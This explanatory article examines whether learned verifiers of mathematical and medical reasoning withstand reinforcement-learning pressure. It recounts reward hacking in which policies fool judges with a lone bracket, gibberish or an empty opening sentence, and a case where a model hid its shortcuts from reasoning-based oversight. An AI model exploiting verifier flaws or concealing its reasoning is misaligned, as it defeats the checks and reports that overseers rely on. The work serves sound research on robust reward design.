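# Do learned verifiers of reasoning hold up when a policy is trained against them?

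## What is a learned verifier of reasoning, and what would it mean for one to hold up?

A learned verifier of reasoning is a machine-learning model, usually a language model, that judges whether an answer, or the argument leading to it, is correct. Developers use verifiers to choose among candidate solutions and to supply the reward when they train another language model by reinforcement learning. During this training, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to a question, the verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

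Correctness affects training only through the verifier's score. The score is therefore a proxy for the true reward, which is whether the answer or the reasoning is correct. A policy can raise this proxy reward by reasoning better or by finding wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls.

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where this danger looks small. A program extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. In mathematics, such a rule-based verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it does reject right ones. It may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025)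 tested three popular mathematics checkers and found precision above 99% but an average recall of only 86%, so about one correct response in seven was marked wrong. Recall was lower for stronger models, and it dropped below 60% on general-science questions. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) records a checker that rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x merely because the policy had put it in a typeset box.

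Better rules fix some of this. But many questions have no reference answer that a program could match, and a check on the final answer doesn't examine how the policy reached it, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks. Learned verifiers are meant to address both problems.

### Kinds of learned verifier

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole response. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so in principle it can reject a correct answer that rests on a faulty step. In *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, the outcome model takes a problem, a solution and the question of whether the answer is correct, and outputs yes or no. The process model labels every step "correct" or "incorrect" and then gives a final verdict.

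Verifiers also differ in how they produce a score. A discriminative verifier outputs only a number or a verdict, while a generative judge first writes text, often reasoning about the answer. Process models can be generative too. *ScalePRM* also trains one that writes a rationale before judging each step, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists a family of them. The extra text can help with hard cases, since the judge may work through a conversion or a calculation. But it also gives the policy's answer more chances to influence the judge, as Huang and colleagues point out.

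Judges also differ in whether they see a reference answer. A judge with a reference only has to decide whether two expressions agree, while a judge without one must in effect work out whether the solution is right. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that see references, measured the effect of removing them. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 80.2% for Qwen3-235B and from 83.3% to 75.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, and most models lost between 5 and 18 points. However, a reference answer does little to help a judge assess the reasoning. A judge that only compares final answers will, like a rule-based checker, miss bad arguments that reach the right answer.

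### From step scores to one reward

A PRM scores each step of a solution, but choosing between two solutions requires a single score for each. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists three common rules for combining the step scores: take the minimum, the last, or the average. Other rules multiply or add them. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) stresses that the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. For example, if solution A has three good steps and one bad one, and solution B has two mediocre steps, the average can favor A while the minimum favors B.

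| Rule | A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | B: 0.7, 0.7 | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.7 | B |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.49 | B |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.7 | A |
| Sum | 2.9 | 1.4 | A |

Which rule makes sense depends on what the step scores mean. If a score estimates the probability that the step is correct, the minimum or the product is reasonable, because one wrong step breaks the argument. Many PRMs instead learn from Monte Carlo estimates, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that such a score predicts success from the current step onward, and that the last score already reflects the whole solution. In its tests, the last-step rule did clearly better than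 the product or minimum for these PRMs.

Reinforcement learning conventionally sums the step scores, because the standard theory defines the value of an action as the total of the rewards that follow it. With positive step scores, a policy can then collect more reward by writing more steps, and the possible total grows with the length of the solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sum with the minimum of the remaining step scores, so the value stays within the range of a single score and the worst step determines it. With the same PRM, training collapsed almost from the start under the sum, while the minimum reached the performance of rule-based rewards in about 30% of the training steps. A verifier's apparent robustness therefore depends partly on how its scores are combined, and a comparison between two PRMs means little if the experimenters combined their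 scores differently.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the experiments on reasoning verifiers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy samples a group of G answers, and the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go, and a penalty term discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model. When a PRM supplies the rewards, *DeepSeekMath* normalizes the step scores in the same way and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores of the steps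 that end at or after it.

If the verifier accepts one of four answers to a question, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the verifier has accepted a wrong answer and rejected a right one, the update pushes the policy towards the wrong answer and away from the right one, just as strongly as it would have done the reverse. If the verifier accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

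According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of biasing training towards questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In a group of 64 with a single accepted answer, that answer's advantage is about +7.9. A rare success on a hard question should be strongly reinforced, but a wrong answer that the verifier accepts by a rare mistake is reinforced just as strongly.

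A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on one mathematics benchmark a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. What counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wants to reward. If the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through a flawed step is also a false positive.

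Were such errors purely random, their effect would be easy to predict. Subtracting the group mean cancels the constant part of the error, and the remaining learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

For the two verifiers above, J is about 0.90 and 0.50, so the policy would learn in the same direction from both, but more slowly from the language model. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor somewhat.) The formula assumes that a verifier's mistakes don't depend on the content of the response. With learned verifiers they often do, and a policy can learn to produce whatever feature triggers the mistake.

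### The overoptimization curves of 2022

The classic measurement of what happens under such pressure predates reasoning verifiers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

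They did this in two ways. Best-of-N means sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score; the policy itself does not change. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, and it followed these curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting policy. The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Each method has its own coefficients. β changes with the size of the proxy model for both methods, while α changes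 for best-of-N but stays nearly the same for reinforcement learning.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve gives a true reward of 1.00 at d = 1. The true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, falls to 0.98 at d = 5, and reaches zero at about d = 7.4, where all the benefit of training is gone. The proxy score rises throughout, so the run would look successful to someone who watched only the training reward.

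The best-of-N curve is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better within that data, and the proxy keeps rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Noise alone does not explain why the true reward falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the expected true reward, though by less than it raises the proxy score.

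One example from the paper shows both the effect and a limit of the set-up. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are much noisier than the averages. The gold model was also a learned model that scored some answers oddly, which is a reason to be careful when one model is used as the measure of truth for another.

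*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also appears in methods that optimize a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. But the earlier curves come from GPT-3-era models and general instructions, so their constants and exact shape may not carry over to verifiers of mathematical reasoning.

### Why best-of-N is a milder test than a training run

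Researchers often evaluate verifiers by best-of-N because it takes little compute. Best-of-N can also lead to reward hacking, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that it does when N is large. But the distribution of selected outputs moves away from the original policy slowly as N grows. The KL divergence between them is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

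This is because best-of-N can only choose among answers the starting policy already writes. Suppose some string fools the verifier every time and the starting policy produces it once in a million answers. The chance that it appears among 64 samples is about 0.006%. This matters because, according to the intuition in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), outputs that are unlikely under the starting policy are also more likely to involve reward hacking.

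A training run draws far more samples and reinforces the ones the verifier rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and about 144,000 questions, so one pass over the data would yield about nine million answers, and the one-in-a-million string would appear nine times on average. If it appears in a group where the verifier rejects every other answer, it gets the advantage of +7.9 computed above. The updated policy writes it a little more often, the verifier rewards it again, and it stops being rare. Gao and colleagues saw this compounding in the aggregate. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

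In their experiments, best-of-N raised and then lowered the gold score over a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They warn, however, against using KL to compare the two methods. The more important difference is how far each method can move from the starting policy in practice. A verifier that picks well among 64 samples can rank the starting policy's answers, but this is little evidence that it can rank the answers of a policy trained for a thousand steps to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

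### Two kinds of test, and a standard

A fixed-data test evaluates a verifier on examples that did not arise from optimizing against it, such as a benchmark of labelled solutions. In a closed-loop test, experimenters train a policy on the verifier's reward and track the true reward separately. Best-of-N is close to a fixed-data test.

A verifier's accuracy on fixed data can be a poor guide to how well it holds up when a policy is trained against it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had missed. On fixed data, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. When they used the judge as part of the reward, its verdicts matched real correctness for about 450 iterations, but then the training reward rose sharply while the true reward fell steeply. Without the fine-tuning, the same judge was less accurate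 on the benchmark but showed no such break in the same set-up. Accuracy on fixed data is measured on one set of answers, and training changes the kind of answers the judge has to assess. Differences between models can matter even when no model is trained against the judge. Gupta and Joshi mention a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

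A closed-loop test needs a second measure of correctness, and its conclusions are only as reliable as that measure. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a larger model with access to the reference answer, grade the answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. In a separate check, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring the policy's outputs again with a panel of verifiers it never trained on, since a policy that has really improved should score well with both the panel and the verifier used in training.

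The cleanest option is a task where a program can compute the truth. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, for which they could calculate exactly which features determined each decision. One flawed reward, the proxy, gave credit whenever the cited features were sufficient to fix the decision, even if the model also cited irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the proxy score was 0.940 and the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the exact reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905, so the task was not too hard to learn. The flawed reward was a program, so the experiment does not directly show what learned verifiers get wrong, but it illustrates a complete measurement, with a proxy score, a true score and a control run.

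A verifier holds up if the true reward keeps rising with the proxy reward during training and does not later collapse. Both may level off together once the policy has learned what it can, but the verifier has failed if the true reward stalls while the proxy keeps rising, even if the true reward never falls. A verifier can make some errors and still meet this standard. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where judges tick off criteria in a list, a policy trained on a weak judge peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, while one trained on a stronger judge was still improving at the final checkpoint, at 0.316. The stronger judge held up even though it gave some credit that a reference panel refused. This result covers only that policy and that many steps, and the fine-tuned judge of Huang and colleagues would also have met the standard if its run had stopped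 at iteration 400.

Counterfactual training, one proposal for making verifiers hold up longer, uses pairs of examples that differ in one controlled respect. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, a program corrupts a single step of a correct argument and recomputes everything after it. Contrastive training teaches the verifier to score the good example in each pair above the bad one, in the hope that it will rely on the step that differs and not on features, such as length or tone, that tend to accompany correct work.

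## What happens when a policy is trained against a learned verifier?

Experiments that train a policy against a learned verifier of reasoning have had mixed results. Some verifiers improved the policy more than a rule-based reward did. Others looked about as accurate on benchmarks, but training against them produced a policy that answered mathematics problems with a single bracket, which the verifier accepted.

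### The judge that accepted brackets

Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR, a set of mathematics problems with short reference answers. They used GRPO with 1,024 questions per batch and eight answers per question. They set no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so training could move the policy far from it if that raised the reward.

The hybrid reward used a rule-based checker to compare each final answer with the reference, then a small judge to review only the answers the checker had rejected. The judge could therefore add rewards but not remove them. This helps when a correct answer is in unusual notation, but the judge can also wrongly reward an incorrect answer that the checker had rejected.

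The policy trained with rules alone averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, while policies trained with two of the hybrids averaged 57.3% and 57.0%. The benefit was larger on general-science questions, where the rule-based checker marked only 47% of correct answers as correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the policy scored 41.4% when trained with rules alone and 45.0% when a judge was added.

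The exception was the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, judge answers to 1,000 questions, then trained it on the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's, about 20,000 of them. The answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model solving the problems in the ordinary way, so during training the judge probably saw very few responses that were not attempts to solve the problem.

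The policy eventually produced such outputs. When the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's scores, at around iteration 450, most of the exploits were either a single character, such as "{", or a long run of meaningless text. If each iteration used one batch, the policy had written about 3.7 million answers by then.

Once GRPO has reinforced such a trick on one question, the trick carries over to others, because the policy can output the same bracket for any question but has to work out a correct solution to each one.

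The same judge failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's at about step 400. The policy's best average was 55.5%, against 58.7% with rules alone and 60.6% with a different judge. On the science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the training reward ended up roughly 0.2 above GPT-4o's. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its 36.4% before training. The rewards may have diverged earlier in science because the rules missed more correct answers there, which left more of the reward to the judge, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

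Benchmark figures would have given little warning. The table shows the precision and recall of each complete reward, including the rules, on a fixed sample of DeepscaleR answers.

| Judge added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Training reward on DeepscaleR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | Stayed close to GPT-4o's scores |
| Original 1.5B model | 98.6% | 96.8% | Stayed close |
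| Same model, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 97.3% | Broke away after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 99.2% | 97.7% | Stayed close |

At a precision of 98.3%, about one accepted answer in 60 is wrong. That is only slightly worse than the original model's figure, and the wrong answers in this sample were ordinary mistakes.

The last row shows xVerify-3B-Ia, a judge that other researchers had fine-tuned for verification and that outputs only a verdict. In that run, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's scores never exceeded 0.004. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, rose to 21.7% by step 550 with no late collapse. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of judge because a policy can learn to steer a judge's written reasoning. Their argument is plausible, but this run can't isolate the effect of omitting the reasoning, because xVerify-3B-Ia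 also has twice as many parameters as the judge that failed and was trained on different data. The run does show that fine-tuning a judge doesn't necessarily make it exploitable.

The comparison between the original model and its fine-tuned version is cleaner because they have the same size and architecture, but their prompts differed, at least in the fixed-data tests. The original model's prompt contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsensical ones, such as random strings. The fine-tuned model's prompt was longer and included the question. If Huang and colleagues kept these prompts during policy training, the prompts may account for some of the difference between the models.

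### Process reward models as the only reward

In the hybrid design, rules still supplied much of the reward. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used only a PRM's score as the reward. They trained a much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME.

The experiments used two PRMs, which measure different things. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the reward was the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest step score.

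With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. If the score is read as a probability, 0.8 means that 80% of solutions should succeed. Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy's entire output was the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

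Nothing in that sentence is false, so a model that looks for wrong steps has no error to penalize. Using the minimum step score as the reward makes this worse, because adding a step can lower the reward but never raise it. The safest solution is therefore one harmless step. Cheng and colleagues adopted the minimum to stop policies from padding their solutions, but it creates an incentive to stop early. This does not always lead to collapse, since their own run with the minimum went well.

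Low accuracy alone does not prove that the policy exploited the PRM. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rarely solves AIME problems, so accuracy might have stayed close to zero even with a perfect verifier, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group is wrong and gets no reward. The rise in reward is better evidence of exploitation. The PRMs gave high scores to solutions that were almost never correct, whereas a perfect verifier's reward would have stayed near zero along with the accuracy.

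The choice of problems also makes this a harsh test. A policy that can solve some of its training problems can earn more reward by learning to solve similar ones. This policy could solve almost none of them, so GRPO mostly had only differences in the PRM's scores for wrong solutions to reinforce. The experiment shows that a policy can find a PRM's weaknesses when it has few other ways to raise its reward. It is weaker evidence of how fast a stronger policy would find them on problems it can solve, and Tiwari and colleagues did not report a comparison run with an exact reward.

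### How much of the gain was style?

Tiwari and colleagues also asked what the policy had learned from the Skywork PRM. They took the policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. If the PRM was scoring the solutions on their content, the rewording should not lower their scores.

| Solutions scored by the Skywork PRM | Average reward |
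| --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Policy after training, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169, or about 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style. They call the remaining 0.226, or 57%, the content component.

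Much of the surviving 57% probably reflects wrong content that the PRM scores highly rather than better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly changed. The test separates the effect of wording on the PRM's score from the effect of mathematical content, and a policy can exploit either.

The 43% figure also assumes that rephrasing affects the score only by removing style. In fixed-data tests, rephrasing lowered the score of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that rewording itself has little effect. But the comparison does not include rephrased solutions from the untrained policy. The true share of style would be higher than 43% if the rewriting introduced phrases that the PRM scores highly, and lower if it introduced clumsy phrases that reduce the score.

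A verifier of reasoning can score only what the policy writes down, so the policy can leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to mention its shortcuts less often but kept taking them. The share of reward hacks that it carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

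### Weak and strong judges with the same checklist

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* varies the quality of the verifier over a wide range, which neither experiment on mathematics did, but it uses open-ended medical and science questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

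The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in separate runs for each of two subjects, medicine and science. All other settings were identical. A panel of three larger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

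With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. To see where the extra reward came from, the experimenters looked at 300 test questions every 25 iterations and picked out the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

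| Subject and judge | Exploitation rate during training |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine, weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of what the weak judge newly credited was absent, according to the whole panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, with that share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to a small policy.

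Requiring all three panel models to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative, but it still counts some errors unrelated to exploitation. A judge that is inconsistent on a borderline criterion will sometimes credit it at one checkpoint after rejecting it at the previous one, which counts as a new credit. Once real improvement slows, these flips make up a larger share of new credits, so the rate can rise even if the policy has learned no new exploits. The separate decline on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, is therefore important evidence. By step 450, the policy trained on the weak judge had lost a quarter of its gain there, while the one trained on the strong judge was still improving.

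The experimenters sorted 53,447 of the judges' mistakes into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

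The study also includes a way to detect the problem without a panel. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt, and the experimenters compare how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric. When the two probabilities are close, the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The weak judge's reward, by contrast, kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The measure takes little enough compute to help decide when to stop training, but it cannot show which criteria the judge got wrong.

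### When the verdict is right and the reward is still wrong

The strong judge prevented most of the false credit, but the policy trained against it did not improve by every measure. After the medical run, a panel of judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer to the original policy's on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original policy's answer on 78.4%.

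In these rubric-free judgements, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on a check that a claim was true. The policy's answers became longer and denser with claims, including false ones.

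This link is only a correlation, since the experiments did not include training on rubrics with different weights. The panel's overall impression is also an imperfect measure of medical correctness. Still, by this measure, the better judge helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one.

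The empty sentence scored by the Qwen PRM is a similar case. The PRM correctly found no error in it, but the reward failed because it did not also require progress towards a solution. Counterfactual training on pairs that differ in one corrupted step can teach a PRM to detect errors it used to miss. But even a PRM that detects every error will give full marks to a solution that makes no claims, unless its training or the rest of the reward also penalizes such solutions.

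### What separated the runs that failed from those that held up

One rubric judge was much more accurate than the other, agreeing with the panel about 9 to 16 percentage points more often, and it held up better in both subjects. Small differences in accuracy did not predict much, as the hybrid rewards on DeepscaleR show.

The most complete failures also involved exploits that the policy could use on any question, because a bracket, a string of gibberish and a sentence announcing a solution all require no knowledge of the problem. The weak rubric judge had no single exploit of this kind. The policy trained against it had to write an answer on the right topic to get undeserved credit, and the real quality of its answers declined gradually instead of collapsing.

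A reliable reward for correct answers probably helps, but it was not enough in the hybrid design. The rules rewarded correct answers throughout, and the policy could solve many of the problems, yet it still switched to brackets once the judge accepted them. The Skywork and Qwen PRMs were used without such a reward, and the second run failed within 100 steps.

Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per setting, and several change more than one thing at a time. Whether a run held up may also depend partly on the policy. In separate probes, the original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted many nonsensical answers too, although no policy exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were not strong enough to find the weakness. If so, the same judge could fail against a stronger policy.

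## What do verifiers learn in place of checking the reasoning?

A verifier learns from solutions that people or programs have labelled right or wrong, and it can match most of those labels without checking the reasoning. If correct solutions in the training data tend to be tidier or longer than wrong ones, the verifier can predict the labels quite well from tidiness and length. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning.

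The problem is older than language-model verifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach. Another is a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

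They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. A test on images like the training images could not have revealed this, because both rules give the right answers there. More data of the same kind doesn't help much, since most photographs of cows contain grass.

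### A grader that reads only a cue

Suppose a verifier is trained on 1,000 solutions, half of them correct. A surface cue, such as the phrase "we can check that", appears in 80% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the cue | 400 | 100 |
| Without the cue | 100 | 400 |

A grader that accepts every solution with the cue and rejects the rest is right 800 times out of 1,000. It would also score 80% on a held-out test from the same source. Used as a reward, it favors correct solutions at first. Its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20%, so the learning signal J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

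But the policy controls whether its solutions contain the phrase. If it learned to solve every problem and kept using the phrase as often as correct solutions do now, its average reward would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If it added the phrase to every solution and learned no mathematics, its reward would rise to 1.0. The grader would then accept all 1,000 solutions, 500 of them wrong, and J would be zero. Because every solution would be accepted, the reward would not push the policy to reason better or drop the phrase.

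Real reward models usually combine such cues with better evidence. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the mathematics part of RewardBench, a popular benchmark of paired responses, every correct response puts its answer in a typeset box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced reward models' accuracy in picking the correct response from above 95% to as low as 73%. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen from 100% to zero, so even the worst affected model was using other information too. The original benchmark could not show how much of a model's accuracy came from the format.

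### What the training labels teach

A process reward model (PRM) can learn the wrong thing from its training labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, Alibaba's Qwen team first labelled its data by Monte Carlo estimation, counting a step as correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A good model can recover from a wrong step, which is then labelled correct. Because the label records whether the model can still reach the right answer, a PRM that predicts it well may have learned to forecast success rather than check the step.

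The team compared a PRM trained on 860,000 samples labelled this way with one trained on 264,000 samples that people had labelled. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, and its score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The PRM with human labels scored 56.5 and the other scored 40.1. When the same PRMs chose the best of eight solutions, the one with human labels did slightly worse, averaging 64.9% against 65.9%. This best-of-N test checks only the final answer, so it can favor the PRM that is worse at finding errors.

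ProcessBench also contains solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that nine PRMs found the error in 4% to 38% of these cases on average. The Qwen team trained two more PRMs only on samples where a language model agreed with the Monte Carlo labels about the error, and these found it in 54% and 58% of cases. Four of the nine other PRMs gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. The final step usually contains the answer, so these four worked largely as outcome reward models.

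Another cause may be that most steps in the training data are correct. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that 73.1% of steps in PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset in the comparison above, were correct, although only 14.2% of whole solutions were. A PRM could therefore get nearly three quarters of the labels right by accepting every step. They also report that, on another benchmark, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones.

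That PRM was not trained on PRM800K, so the dataset's imbalance can't directly explain its leniency, but its own training data may have been similarly imbalanced. In early experiments, the Qwen team removed every step after the first wrong one, so a solution that went wrong at step six supplied five correct steps and one wrong step. Not every PRM is lenient, however. GenPRM-7B, a generative PRM in the same comparison, correctly identified 74% of wrong steps but only 52% of correct ones.

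### Consistent or correct?

A more sophisticated shortcut is to check whether a solution is consistent with itself. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) looked for this shortcut by removing or altering parts of a reward model's input. It used a small Skywork PRM to score 32 solutions to each question and measured the absolute change in each score when the input changed.

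Removing the question changed the verifiers' scores least. Cutting the second half of a solution usually changed them more, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question had a moderate effect. Replacing the numbers in the question but not in the solution had a larger effect, especially on simple word problems.

Reward models then chose among several solutions with the same alterations in place. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four mathematics benchmarks.

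| What the reward model saw | Skywork PRM, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question, second half of solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question, first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Unrelated question, full solution | 65.4% | 24.0% |

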